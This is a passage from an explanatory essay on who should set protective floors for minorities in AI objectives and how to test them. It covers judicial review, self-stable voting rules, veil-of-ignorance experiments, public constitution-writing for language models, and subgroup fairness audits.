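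Fallon (2008), in *The Core of an Uneasy Case for Judicial Review*, argues that legislatures and courts should both be able to veto laws that might reasonably be thought to violate fundamental rights. If violating rights is usually worse than protecting them too much, a second veto makes sense even if courts understand rights no better than legislatures do. He compares this to criminal trials, which accept that some guilty people will go free in order to convict fewer innocent ones.

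Suppose a legislature and a court each miss 30% of rights violations, independently of each other. Only 9% get past both. But if each also mistakenly blocks 10% of harmless policies, together they block 19%. The second veto is worthwhile only if a missed violation is much worse than a mistaken block.

Mistaken vetoes can hurt the people who most need help. Waldron notes that American courts struck down 170 labour laws between 1880 and 1935. In the town example, a court veto helps the minority if C is in force and the majority wants to replace it with A. But if A is in force, a mistaken veto of B leaves every minority resident with 1 instead of 5.

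Hutchinson (2008), in *A 'Hard Core' Case Against Judicial Review*, questions whether such comparisons are possible. Saying that a court misses 30% of violations assumes a reliable way to recognise a violation, and he doubts that anyone has one. He concludes that arguments about which institution gets better results ultimately depend on views about who is entitled to decide. His conclusion seems too sweeping for extreme cases, since most people would agree that destitution is a harm, but it is more convincing about the choice between a floor of 5 and a floor of 6.

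Courts can also have powers short of a veto. Waldron describes several national systems. The last column shows how each would apply to a town whose legislature adopts A despite a legal right to at least 5.

| Country | What courts can do about a law that violates rights | Result in the town |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Refuse to apply it | The court blocks A |
| Canada | Refuse to apply it, unless the legislature has declared that it operates "notwithstanding" certain rights | The court blocks A unless the legislature openly overrides the right |
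| United Kingdom | Declare it incompatible with human rights, which leaves it in force but lets a minister start a fast-track change | A stays while the government decides what to do |
| New Zealand | Interpret it in a way that respects rights, if the wording allows | A stays if its wording is clear |

The British system resembles a soft constraint. The majority can keep a policy that breaches the floor, but it suffers politically for doing so.

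Waldron's objection is also limited to courts that override laws passed by an elected legislature. He notes that almost everyone accepts that courts can make officials follow the law. An agency that adopts an AI-designed payment formula is carrying out a law, so his argument doesn't count against a court that holds the agency to a floor the legislature has enacted. Under reasonably good conditions, the most defensible arrangement seems to be for the legislature to set the floor, developers to build it into the system, and courts to check that they did. This arrangement does little for the minority if the legislature refuses to set a floor.

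### The affected group

Members of the protected group know best what harms them. An outsider might guarantee a minimum income to people who care more about schooling in their own language, or set a floor too low and never feel the consequences.

But a group that sets its own floor also decides how much other people must give up. In the town, the minority would choose D, which gives each majority resident 5 less than A. Members of the group may also disagree. If 11 of the 20 minority residents want cash and nine want a school, a vote among them could repeat the problem of majority rule on a smaller scale by leaving the nine with nothing they value.

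One response is for the legislature to set the most that each majority resident must give up relative to A, and for the minority to choose any policy within that limit. A limit of 2 would lead to B, a limit of 3 to C, and a limit of 5 to D. This is most useful when the options differ in kind, such as cash and a school. The legislature still decides how generous to be, but it no longer has to guess what the group needs.

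### A randomly selected assembly

A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen by lot to study a question and make recommendations. Its members have no election to win, no party to obey, and time to hear evidence, so there is good reason to expect a more considered answer from them than from a quick vote.

Random selection also reproduces the population's majority, so an assembly that mirrored the town would still choose A if each member voted for the option that paid them most. A small assembly might not include anyone from the minority. If organisers draw 12 people from a large population with a 20% minority, there is a 7% chance that none of them belongs to it. With a 2% minority, even an assembly of 100 has a 13% chance of including nobody from the group. Reserving seats for the minority ensures that its members can speak, but the majority can still outvote them.

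Supporters answer that listening to the people affected may change how members vote, and that the assembly can require more than a simple majority. It is harder to make the assembly accountable, because voters did not choose its members and cannot remove them. Organisers also influence the result when they select the experts and write the question. Giving the legislature the final say would make someone accountable, but the majority's representatives would then be choosing the constraints again. An assembly is therefore easier to justify as a source of proposals than as the body that sets the constraints.

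### Choosing the chooser

Even if one of these bodies were clearly the best, the town would still need a way to appoint it. If residents decide by majority vote, the 80 can pick whichever body will favour A. If they use another procedure, somebody must have chosen that procedure, which raises the same question of who should choose.

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock raised this problem in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), starting with how a voting rule can burden an individual. The fewer votes a decision needs, the more easily other people can impose a policy that hurts you. Requiring more votes makes you safer, but agreement takes longer and a few holdouts can demand concessions. The best rule minimises these two burdens combined, and it need not be a simple majority.

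In a made-up example, a group of 100 people requires k votes to make a decision. The expected loss from being outvoted is 100 − k, and the loss from bargaining is k²/160.

| Votes required | Cost of being outvoted | Cost of bargaining | Total | Total if being outvoted costs twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 49 | 16.3 | 65.3 | 114.3 |
| 80 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| 100 | 0 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 62.5 |

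With the original figures, requiring 80 votes is best. If being outvoted does twice as much harm, requiring unanimity is best. A bad constitution is especially harmful because it affects many later decisions, and Buchanan and Tullock argued that people should choose constitutions by near-unanimous agreement.

They thought such agreement was realistic because people choosing a constitution don't know which side they will be on in future disputes. Someone who might later be in the minority has a selfish reason to protect minorities.

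However, this uncertainty does not guarantee protection. Suppose the town's residents choose a floor before learning which group they will join, and each has an 80% chance of joining the majority. If they care only about their average payment, A is best at 8.2, and all 100 would agree to have no effective floor. They would agree on B only if they were risk-averse, with an α between about 0.56 and 4.4 in the welfare functions above.

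Once residents know which group they are in, unanimity shares the 85% rule's drawback of keeping A in place if it is already in force. Unanimity also needs its own justification, because nobody has voted to require it.

### Rules that survive their own use

Barberà and Jackson (2004), in *Choosing How to Choose*, approach the regress differently by asking which voting rules would last if people could use the rule itself to vote on replacing it.

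In their model, n people vote on whether to keep the status quo or make a change. A rule is a number s, and a change passes if at least s people vote for it. People choose the rule before they know what the proposal will be, but each voter i knows the probability p_i that they will want the change. A voter gets 1 if the result is the one they want and 0 if it isn't, so each rule s gives voter i an expected payoff U_i(s). A rule is self-stable if, for every other rule s′,

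number of voters with U_i(s′) > U_i(s) is less than s

In other words, no alternative has enough supporters to replace the rule under the rule's own terms.

Barberà and Jackson give an example with ten voters: six reformers, who each have a 99% chance of wanting a change, and four conservatives, who each have a 1% chance. When choosing a voting rule, a reformer wants a proposal to pass if, given the number of supporters, she is more likely than not to be one of them. If there are three supporters, they are almost certainly all reformers, so her chance of being one is slightly less than 3 in 6, and she would rather the proposal failed. If there are four, her chance is nearly 4 in 6, and she would rather it passed. Reformers therefore prefer a rule requiring four votes. By the same reasoning, conservatives prefer one requiring eight.

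| Votes required | Who wants to change the rule | Can they? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | All ten want to raise it to 4 | Yes |
| 4 | Four conservatives want to raise it | Yes |
| 5 or 6 | Six reformers want to lower it to 4 | Yes |
| 7 | Six reformers want to lower it, four conservatives want to raise it to 8 | No |
| 8 | Six reformers want to lower it | No |
| 9 or 10 | All ten want to lower it to 8 | Yes |

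Only the rules requiring 7 or 8 votes are self-stable. Ordinary majority rule, which requires six votes here, is not, because the six reformers would use it to make change easier. Both stable rules let the conservative minority block a change that only the reformers want. Once adopted, that protection would last, but the model does not cover how the group would come to adopt it.

Some societies have no self-stable rule. Barberà and Jackson describe five voters whose chances of wanting change are 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 3/8 and 3/16. The first three prefer requiring two votes for change, the fourth prefers three and the fifth prefers four. If the rule requires three votes, the first three voters lower the requirement to two, which then allows the last two voters to raise it back to three. Requirements of one, four and five do not last either.

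Many constitutions avoid this by making their voting rules harder to change than ordinary laws. Barberà and Jackson represent such a constitution as a pair (s, S), where passing an ordinary proposal takes s votes and changing s takes S votes. The constitution is self-stable if no alternative to s has S supporters. They prove that majority rule for ordinary decisions, with unanimity for amendments, is always self-stable, because at least one person will always object to raising the majority requirement and at least one to lowering it.

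A two-thirds requirement for amendments is not always enough. In another example, 11 of 16 voters, just over two-thirds, want to make change easier than majority rule allows.

A rule is especially fragile when changing it takes fewer votes than acting under it. California used to require a two-thirds vote to approve certain school bonds and taxes, but a simple majority could change that requirement through a ballot measure. In 2000, a measure lowering the threshold to 55% passed with 53.4% of the vote.

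A floor in an AI system's objective has the same weakness. If 51 of the town's 100 residents can change the floor, the 80 majority residents can remove it. If a change needs 81 votes, they can't, but a shift of one person from the minority to the majority would give them enough. Requiring unanimity protects a minority of any size. But higher thresholds also make mistakes harder to correct. If the town starts with a floor of 10, which no policy can meet, 20 residents can stop the town from lowering it under the 81-vote rule, and a single resident can under unanimity.

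The results offer a practical answer to one part of the regress. S can also govern changes to itself, so the town does not need an endless series of higher rules. Even an agreement that people reach while uncertain about their future positions needs to be self-stable, or they may vote it out once they learn those positions.

The results do not settle who should choose first or what the floor should be. Barberà and Jackson say they are not judging which constitutions are better, and a constitution that always led to A could be stable. Their model also covers only yes-or-no votes in which everyone has equal weight and cares only about winning. The town's residents care about how much they gain or lose, so the results apply to a floor only by analogy.

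### Reporting who set a constraint

AI researchers have begun to ask for these choices to be made openly. In an early paper, *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Conitzer and colleagues argued that developers should use the theory of collective decisions to decide who gives feedback, what form it takes and how to combine it. Those questions mostly concern the democratic part of a hybrid objective, but a group that chooses a constraint also has to answer them.

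In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) survey 70 works on how language models handle human disagreement. They ask researchers to report what they constrain, who defines the constraint, and whether it disproportionately suppresses some populations. A report on the town's floor might look like this.

| Question | Answer for a floor of 5 |
|---|---|
| What does it rule out? | Policy A, which pays minority residents less than 5 |
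| Who set it? | The town council set the level, and the developer estimated the payments |
| Whose preferred options does it remove? | The first choice of all 80 majority residents and of no minority residents |
| What does each group get? | Majority residents get 8 instead of 10, and minority residents get 5 instead of 1 |
| Who can change it? | Any 81 of the 100 residents |

Wu and Bodhwani's request covers the first three rows. The fourth row is needed because a count of removed options can be misleading. This floor removes the favourite policy of 80% of the town, but those residents still receive more than the people the floor protects. The last row shows whether the protection is likely to survive.

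Wu and Bodhwani also want developers to separate what people believe from what a system should do about it. The town could publish the 80 to 20 vote for A next to the floor that excluded A, so nobody mistakes B for the voters' first choice. Publishing both gives voters and courts something specific to challenge, though it does not give a developer the authority to set the floor. For high-stakes uses, Wu and Bodhwani say the aggregation rule and the constraint may both need justification through public participation or an institution, but they leave open which institution.

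## What people chose when they were asked

Buchanan and Tullock expected people to protect minorities if they chose the rules before learning whether they would be in one, though the town's residents might not. Researchers have asked people to make this kind of choice, first about how to share income and more recently about how AI systems should behave.

### Choosing a rule before knowing one's income

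In *Choosing Justice*, Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992) report experiments with groups of five students at two universities in the United States, one in Canada and one in Poland. Each group had to agree on a rule for distributing income before its members knew what they would earn. In most of the experiments, the researchers then randomly assigned each student to one of five income classes and paid them accordingly.

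The students first read about four rules, passed a test on them and practised on sample distributions, where every $10,000 of yearly income was worth $1 in pay. The two middle columns below show what each rule selects in one of these practice rounds. The last column shows how many of the 81 groups that reached a decision chose each rule.

| Rule | Average income | Lowest income | Groups choosing it |
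|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average with a floor (here $12,000) | $20,000 | $12,000 | 63 (78%) |
| Highest average | $26,000 | $6,000 | 10 (12%) |
| Highest average with a limit on the gap between richest and poorest (here $16,000) | $20,000 | $12,000 | 7 (9%) |
| Highest floor | $19,000 | $13,000 | 1 (1%) |

The most popular rule has the form of a hybrid objective, with average income in place of votes. Two well-known predictions were largely wrong. The economist John Harsanyi had argued that people who did not know their own position would maximise the average. The philosopher John Rawls, who called this condition a "veil of ignorance", had argued that they would choose maximin, which corresponds to the last row.

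The groups talked for about 25 minutes on average and could propose their own rules. They voted by secret ballot, and unless everyone agreed, the researchers would pick a distribution at random. Many students said nobody should go hungry. They also worried that a high floor would discourage work, and they disliked any cap on what they might earn.

The preference for a floor persisted through several changes to the design. When Frohlich and Oppenheimer removed every reference to justice from the instructions, four of six groups still chose a floor. When they credited students with $40 and had them share out losses instead of gains, 15 of 22 groups chose one. In Poland, then under communist rule, nine of the 12 groups that agreed chose a floor. Seven other groups reached no decision, but the organisers had stopped them at the first deadlock. In North America, groups could keep talking, and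 all of them eventually agreed.

### What the agreement leaves open

The groups agreed on the form of the rule much more than on its level. The average floor was between $10,300 and $11,300 at the three North American sites and $19,700 in Poland. One group set its floor at only $3,600 but still counts as fully supporting a floor. The practice distributions averaged about $21,000, so the typical North American group guaranteed roughly half the average income. For the town, a floor at half the average under policy A would be 4.1, which rules out A and leads to B. But the experiments don't help with the town's harder choice between a floor of 5 and a floor of 6.

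The need for unanimity may also have favoured the floor, because a floor is a natural compromise between the highest average and the highest minimum, and a single student could block either extreme. Five groups decided by majority vote instead, and each chose either a floor or a limit on the income gap. That is evidence against the unanimity explanation, but five groups are too few to rule it out.

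*Choosing Justice* treats these decisions as impartial, but *Biases in choices about fairness* (2015) points out that behind a veil of ignorance, a person's chance of getting each income equals the share of the population who get it. A student who votes for an income floor may therefore just want to protect themselves against a low income.

Insurance protects small groups less well than large ones. Suppose someone chooses between A and B by the Nash rule, without knowing which group they will join. They prefer B when the minority is 20%, but A when it is smaller than about 12%, because the risk of ending up in the minority no longer justifies the lower payment B gives everyone else. Someone who cared about the minority for its own sake might choose B in both cases.

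### Living with the floor

People might support a floor only until they find out what it costs them. In 28 of the experiments, students earned money over three rounds by correcting spelling mistakes, and the better earners paid tax to bring the others up to the guaranteed minimum. Eighteen groups had chosen their own rule, and the researchers imposed a floor on the other ten.

Support for the floor barely changed. Of 105 students, 68 ranked it first before the work began and 66 did so at the end. Satisfaction with the rule was also steady. Of the 101 students with enough data, 58 never changed their answer, 21 ended up more satisfied and 18 less. Taxpayers were at least as satisfied at the end as the people their taxes had supported.

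In groups that had chosen their own rule, the weakest workers became more productive, which reduced the transfers the others had to pay for. Frohlich and Oppenheimer found no such gain in groups where they had imposed the floor. Students who had taken part in the choice were also more satisfied at first, but by the third round the difference was no longer statistically significant. These results offer some support for letting people set a constraint themselves.

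These results are weaker evidence that people will keep a floor. The students only reported their opinions and could not vote to remove it. The sums were also small, and someone taxed a few dollars in a laboratory may feel differently about a permanent tax.

### Choosing a principle for an AI assistant

*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar test at DeepMind, in which an AI system did the distributing. The researchers recruited 2,508 people online for five studies. Each participant harvested trees for a cash bonus in a group of four players. Some players had fields full of trees and others had very few. The other three players were computer programs, although in most of the studies participants thought they were people.

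An AI assistant would add to some players' harvests, and the participant alone chose the principle it followed. The assistant could help the worst-off players, or it could collect as many trees as possible by helping those with the densest fields. Some participants knew which field they had when they chose, and others found out afterwards.

The table shows how much the veil raised the odds of choosing to help the worst off. The odds are the chance of making a choice divided by the chance of not making it. If half of the informed participants chose to help the worst off, an odds ratio of 2.6 would mean that 72% did so behind the veil.

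| Study | Participants | Design | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic task | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
| 2 | 890 | Basic task, larger sample | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3 | 891 | Participants harvest trees in a live game | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
| 4 | 253 | Participants know the others are programs | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
| 5 | 235 | Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | No reliable effect |

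The two large studies give the most trustworthy estimates, which are much lower than the first estimate. The last study suggests that wording matters, because the veil made no clear difference when participants saw charts of what each principle would do but no description in words. However, with only 235 people, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

Weidinger and colleagues also looked at why people made their choices. In the first study, whether a participant mentioned fairness accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5%. This is evidence against the insurance explanation, although people gave their reasons after choosing and may have wanted to look good.

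In Weidinger and colleagues' study, most participants behind the veil chose to help the worst off, whereas only one of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's 81 groups chose the highest floor. The options each study offered probably explain much of the difference. Weidinger and colleagues offered only two principles, which in the town would lead to C and A. Participants could not choose the highest total after a modest guarantee, which would lead to B. Weidinger and colleagues suggest testing such hybrid principles in future work.

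### Whether the choices held

After the harvest, the researchers gave each participant a new field at random and asked which principle they would choose for another round. The informative answers came from people who had benefited from their first choice but would now lose by repeating it.

In study 2, 66% of participants who had chosen behind the veil to help the worst off kept that choice when they would lose by it, compared with 30% of those who had made the same choice knowing their position. Among participants who had first chosen to collect as many trees as possible, 29% of those who had chosen behind the veil and 33% of the others kept their choice when they would lose by it.

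The veil may have produced the gap between 66% and 30% by selecting more committed people, without making anyone more committed. An informed participant with a poor field had a selfish reason to choose help for the worst off, and we would expect a selfish person to switch after moving to a rich field. That reason was weaker behind the veil, so the people who chose the same principle there were more likely to believe in it. The extra round was also hypothetical, so participants lost nothing by keeping their choice. In the studies where participants knew the other players were programs or the principles had no description, the veil had no reliable effect on whether people kept their choice.

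Each principle helped roughly half of the players, so the task had no majority or minority. It shows how people treat the worst off when they might be among the worst off themselves, not how a majority of 80 people treats a minority of 20.

### Public input to a constitution

Choices made in a laboratory experiment affect only the participants. PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023) quotes the researchers as saying they had left open how to run a fair and inclusive process for choosing the values of real systems. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, attempted such a process for a language model.

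Constitutional AI is a method in which a model judges its own answers against a written list of principles, called a constitution, and then trains on those judgments. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) let members of the public write the constitution. They recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. They could not match it by race because the survey company's tools did not allow it, and they excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI.

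Participants on the Polis platform cast 38,252 votes on short statements and submitted 1,127 of their own. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that a constitution could not fulfil, which left 275 statements. Polis sorted the voters into two opinion groups, one almost twice the size of the other. The researchers then ranked the statements by their group-informed consensus score, which multiplies the levels of agreement in the two groups.

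The researchers accepted statements from the top of the ranking until they had 95 distinct ideas, matching the number in Anthropic's own constitution, mainly to keep training reliable. The lowest accepted score was 0.723, and this cut-off largely determined how much power each group had. A statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85% agreement in each. One that everybody in the smaller group wanted would fail if fewer than 72% of the larger group agreed. Each group could therefore block a statement, but needed broad support from the other to add a protection.

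Minorities that did not form an opinion group had much less power. If an ethnic minority makes up 10% of each opinion group and unanimously opposes a statement that everyone else supports, the statement scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and enters the constitution. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. That is accurate for a minority spread across both groups, but it understates the power of a minority that votes together and gets its own group.

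The public added a protection for people with disabilities that Anthropic's own constitution did not specifically cover. Under this principle, the model should choose the answer that is most accessible and adaptable to them. About half of the concepts in the two documents overlapped. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid.

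Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two models scored almost equally well on language and mathematics tests. On a standard test of social stereotypes, the public model was less biased in all nine categories, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. Human raters found the two about equally helpful but slightly preferred the standard model for harmlessness, though the difference was barely statistically significant.

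It is unclear whether the disability principle caused the improvement on disability. Huang and colleagues suggest it as a possible explanation, but bias fell in every category, including those where the two constitutions were similar, and they did not directly measure whether the model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025) notes that researchers had not yet investigated how closely models trained this way follow any particular principle. The constitution also does not rank its principles. If a more accessible answer is less concise, the model has to resolve the conflict itself, so a protection in the list is a soft constraint with no set weight.

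### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI publishes a document called the Model Spec that describes how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States. Without reading the Spec, participants ranked four possible answers to each of several prompts on sensitive subjects and explained their rankings. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

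We can tell little about minorities from an average agreement of 80%. It could mean that everybody agrees with the Spec on four questions out of five, or that 80 people out of 100 always agree and 20 never do, as in the town's vote for A. To distinguish these cases, OpenAI would have to report agreement separately for each group. It focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for future research.

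Researchers and an AI model turned the disagreements with the Spec into proposed changes. OpenAI reviewed these internally, adopting some, postponing others and rejecting the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. The company said it was less likely to change the rules at the top of its hierarchy, which are the closest thing in the Spec to hard constraints. It did not check with the participants that the final proposals matched what they had meant. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls collective alignment a public feedback mechanism, which is a fair description because the participants had no vote on the result.

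This was because people judged individual answers without considering, for example, whether a permissive rule would allow political manipulation on a large scale. But the company could use the same argument to overrule any protection that participants ask for.

### Rating how much a rule matters

In a follow-up, *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published the criteria that the same participants had written or rated for each prompt. A rating of 10 meant that an answer should definitely do what a criterion described, and −10 meant that it should definitely avoid it. For a manager who asked how to avoid hiring women without being sued, the final criteria included challenging the stereotype behind the question and not encouraging advertisements aimed only at men.

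Unlike votes, ratings record how strongly people feel. If the town's 20 minority residents rated a protection at 10 and the 80 majority residents rated it at −2, the average would be 0.4, which favours the protection even though it would lose a vote by 80 to 20. If the majority rated it at −3 instead, the average would be −0.4. Residents have an incentive to exaggerate these ratings, as with the preference vectors in the study by Feffer and colleagues.

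The scoring method also multiplies each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of raters, so a criterion rated by 16 people counts twice as much as one with the same average from a single person. Participants did not see each other's written criteria, so a protection that only one person thought of was rated only by its author. This would disadvantage a member of a small group who noticed a harm that everyone else had missed.

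Hitzig and colleagues released a full version of the data, which keeps conflicting criteria, and a core version, which keeps up to four highly rated and compatible criteria for each prompt. They warn that the core version often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives. In a new test, 982 people preferred the higher-scoring of two answers a little over 60% of the time, whichever version produced the scores. A shorter list that drops minority views can therefore predict typical preferences just as well, so prediction is a poor test of whether a list represents everyone.

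### Would a majority bind itself?

The studies gave people very different amounts of power over a protection.

| Exercise | Did it treat minorities as groups? | What participants could do | Who made the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student income experiments | No, chance decided who was poor | Choose a protection and its level | The students |
| Tree-harvesting task | No | Choose one of two principles | One participant |
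| Collective Constitutional AI | Only as opinion groups | Propose principles and vote on them | Researchers, using the votes and a cut-off they chose |
| OpenAI's 2025 survey | No | Rank and comment on answers | OpenAI |
| CoVal | No | Write and rate criteria | Researchers selected the core criteria, and nobody had to follow them |

In these studies, no majority that knew its own position voted on a binding rule that would protect a known minority at the majority's expense. Participants in the two public exercises gave up little by supporting accessible answers or objecting to sexism. People in the student experiments and behind the veil of ignorance accepted a real risk of losing money, but they were also protecting themselves.

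The closest evidence comes from people who learned their position after choosing. The student taxpayers still supported their floor. In Weidinger and colleagues' second study, two-thirds of those who had chosen behind the veil to help the worst off said they would do so again at their own expense. Both findings suggest that not everyone is selfish, so the town example, in which all 80 majority residents vote for A, is too pessimistic about many real electorates.

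That may still not be enough to pass a floor. If residents vote between a floor of 5 and no floor, the floor needs 51 votes, which means all 20 minority residents and 31 of the 80 majority residents. Suppose the residents first choose behind a veil, and 66% of those who favour the floor still favour it after learning that they belong to the majority. The floor then passes only if at least 59% of those who turn out to be in the majority favoured it at first. If 30% still favour it, as among the participants who had known their position all along, the floor gets at most 44 votes and fails even if everyone favoured it at first.

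These percentages come from a hypothetical question about trees, and real costs would probably lower them. They are a reason to agree on a floor before people know who will pay for it, and to require more than a simple majority to remove it later.

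## Testing whether the protection works

Suppose the town has agreed on a floor of 5 and adopted policy B, which is estimated to give each minority resident exactly 5. That estimate can be wrong from the start or become wrong later. The town can check it in five steps.

| Step | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| 1. Measure the group's outcome on new data from its own members | The group does worse than the training estimates predicted |
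| 2. Report the margin of error | The range of plausible results extends below the floor |
| 3. Check subgroups | People with a particular combination of attributes do much worse than the group as a whole |
| 4. Watch how people respond to the live policy | People change what they contribute, report or apply for, and the group's outcome falls |
| 5. Repeat the test | The group slips below the floor although nobody has changed the rule |

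### New data from the group's own members

Engineers should not judge a finished policy with the same reward model or payment estimates they used to train it. Suppose the floor is 6 and each of ten candidate policies would actually pay minority residents 5. If the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1, each policy has a 16% chance of appearing to meet the floor, and the chance that at least one does is 82%. The system could then choose a policy that pays less than the floor, and scoring it again with the same estimates would repeat the error.

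New measurements don't share those errors. The town can check what minority residents actually received, and a chatbot's engineers can ask group members who supplied no training data whether its answers are acceptable.

The sample should also include people the system never reached. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited Barcelona's public employment service, whose staff use a commercial platform to find and shortlist candidates for employers. People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of the city's workforce, but the data contained none of them. Somebody may have removed them when cleaning the data, or they may never have got into the system. Comparing the candidates in the data with each other would not have revealed that this group was missing.

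Testers should report each group's result separately, because reweighting can narrow a gap partly by making one group worse off. This common fairness method changes how much each training example counts:

weight = (share in the group × share with the outcome) / share in the group with the outcome

If a group has more cases of an illness than its size would suggest, reweighting gives each of those cases a weight below 1, so the trained model predicts the illness less often in that group. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, simulated a minority in which 13.5% of people had a condition and a majority in which 10% did. Reweighting narrowed the gap between the two groups' rates of missed cases, but about three-quarters of the narrowing came from missing more cases in the minority, roughly 82 more per 10,000 members. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so checking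 it would not have revealed the harm. The simulated records were accurate, but Ionescu and colleagues note that reweighting may partly correct a bias when real records undercount a minority's cases.

### The margin of error for a small group

Suppose a survey reaches 1,000 people at random, 50 of them (5%) belong to the protected group, and 70% of respondents are satisfied, both overall and within the group. The usual 95% margin of error is

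1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the satisfaction rate and n is the number of respondents.

| | Respondents | Satisfied | Margin of error | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sample | 1,000 | 70% | ±2.8 points | 67% to 73% |
| Protected group | 50 | 70% | ±12.7 points | 57% to 83% |

This survey cannot confirm that the town has kept a promise that at least 60% of the group will be satisfied. The group's margin of error is about 4.5 (√20) times that of the full sample because the group's sample is 20 times smaller. To measure the group as precisely as the whole population, the town would need 1,000 respondents from the group. A random survey would have to reach 20,000 people to find them, so it is usually cheaper to recruit extra members of the group directly and weight the group's answers to its 5% share of the population when calculating the overall result.

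With samples this small, a finding of "no significant change" is only weak evidence that the protection works. If 35 of the 50 are satisfied one year and 28 of another 50 the next, the rate has dropped by 14 points, but the margin of error for the difference is about 19, so a town that waits for proof of harm would do nothing. The town could instead require proof of safety, passing a policy only if the low end of the estimated range is above the floor, as in the conservative version of the hard constraint. Many adequate policies would then fail because the surveys were small, which is a reason to pay for larger ones.

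The formula accounts only for chance, not for missing data or for satisfied people being more willing to answer. In the Barcelona audit, 24% of records did not give the candidate's gender. Sample sizes can also mislead. Staff shortlisted non-binary candidates 3.5% of the time, based on 285 records, compared with 11.9% for men. By the usual calculation, the true rate for non-binary candidates is between about 2% and 6%. But each record pairs a candidate with a vacancy, so a few people could account for many of the 285, and the real uncertainty is larger. Galdón-Clavell treats the result as indicative only.

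### Combinations of attributes

If ten of the town's minority residents received 7 and the other ten received 3, the group's average would meet the floor of 5, but half its members would fall below it.

A rule can even look fair for each attribute separately and still be as unfair as possible to combinations of them. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a system that approves only black men and white women, in a population with equal numbers of black men, black women, white men and white women.

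| Approval rate | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Separate audits by race and by gender find no difference. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party.

Checking every combination of protected attributes soon becomes impractical. With 20 yes-or-no attributes, each of which a subgroup's definition can require, exclude or ignore, there are about 3.5 billion subgroups. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding the worst-treated subgroup is as hard as a standard prediction problem that no fast method is sure to solve. Their proof also shows that prediction methods can be used for the search, and these often succeed on real data. An auditor can train a simple model to predict who gets a bad outcome from the protected attributes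 alone. If it predicts well, the people it picks out are a subgroup worth examining.

Their training method makes this search part of a game between two algorithms. In each of many rounds, the Auditor finds the subgroup with the largest violation, and the Learner adds a penalty for that violation and retrains. On data about 1,994 US communities with 18 protected attributes, the method produced classifiers that were reasonably accurate and much fairer to subgroups. Kearns and colleagues measured these results on the same data they used for training, so the experiment shows that the search works but not that the protection carries over to new people.

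No classifier that makes mistakes can be fair to every possible subgroup, because it is unfair to the group consisting of everyone it misjudges. Auditors therefore have to limit themselves to subgroups they can describe in terms of protected attributes. The measure that Kearns and colleagues use multiplies the gap in treatment by the subgroup's share of the population. If the result is capped at 0.01, a subgroup of 20% can be at most 5 percentage points from the overall rate, but a subgroup of 5% can be 20 points away. This weighting makes statistical sense, but it gives the smallest groups the least protection. Small groups were also hard to measure in MaxMin-RLHF.

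Searching many subgroups also produces false alarms. If an auditor tests 20 subgroups at the usual 5% level and the tests are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look harmed even if none is. A simple safeguard is to search for badly treated subgroups in half of the data and test them on the other half.

Checks on single attributes are still common, and they miss real problems. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that standard methods, including reweighting, often pass such checks while treating subgroups defined by combinations of attributes very differently. In Barcelona, women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, not a significant difference. Yet staff shortlisted 10.4% of women aged 46 to 55 and 13.3% of men of that age, a ratio below the four-fifths benchmark that US regulators use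 as a warning sign. Men did better at the shortlisting stage in every age group, so this is not a pure case of gerrymandering. The overall hiring figures did not reveal the shortlisting gap or that it was larger for older women.

### Responses to the live policy

A test on past data cannot show whether people would withdraw, as the head player did, or report their preferences strategically, because the people in the data lived under a different policy.

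The most reliable check is to introduce the policy first in randomly chosen districts and compare them with the rest. If the protected group does worse than forecast in those districts but not in the others, the policy is probably responsible. The town should also count the people who leave, stop applying or never apply, since a welfare system can appear to treat a group well after frightening most of its members away.

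Staff also respond to a system. The platform in Barcelona let them filter candidates by sex and age, and nobody recorded whether they did. Galdón-Clavell could not tell how much of each gap came from the platform, the staff or the mix of applicants. Logging how staff use a system takes little effort and makes it much easier to find the cause of a failure.

### Repeating the test

A policy that passes the test can fail later even if no one changes it. Suppose the town pays for the minority's floor from a fixed fund of 100, which gives each of the group's 20 members 5. If five more people join the group, each member gets 4, which is below the floor.

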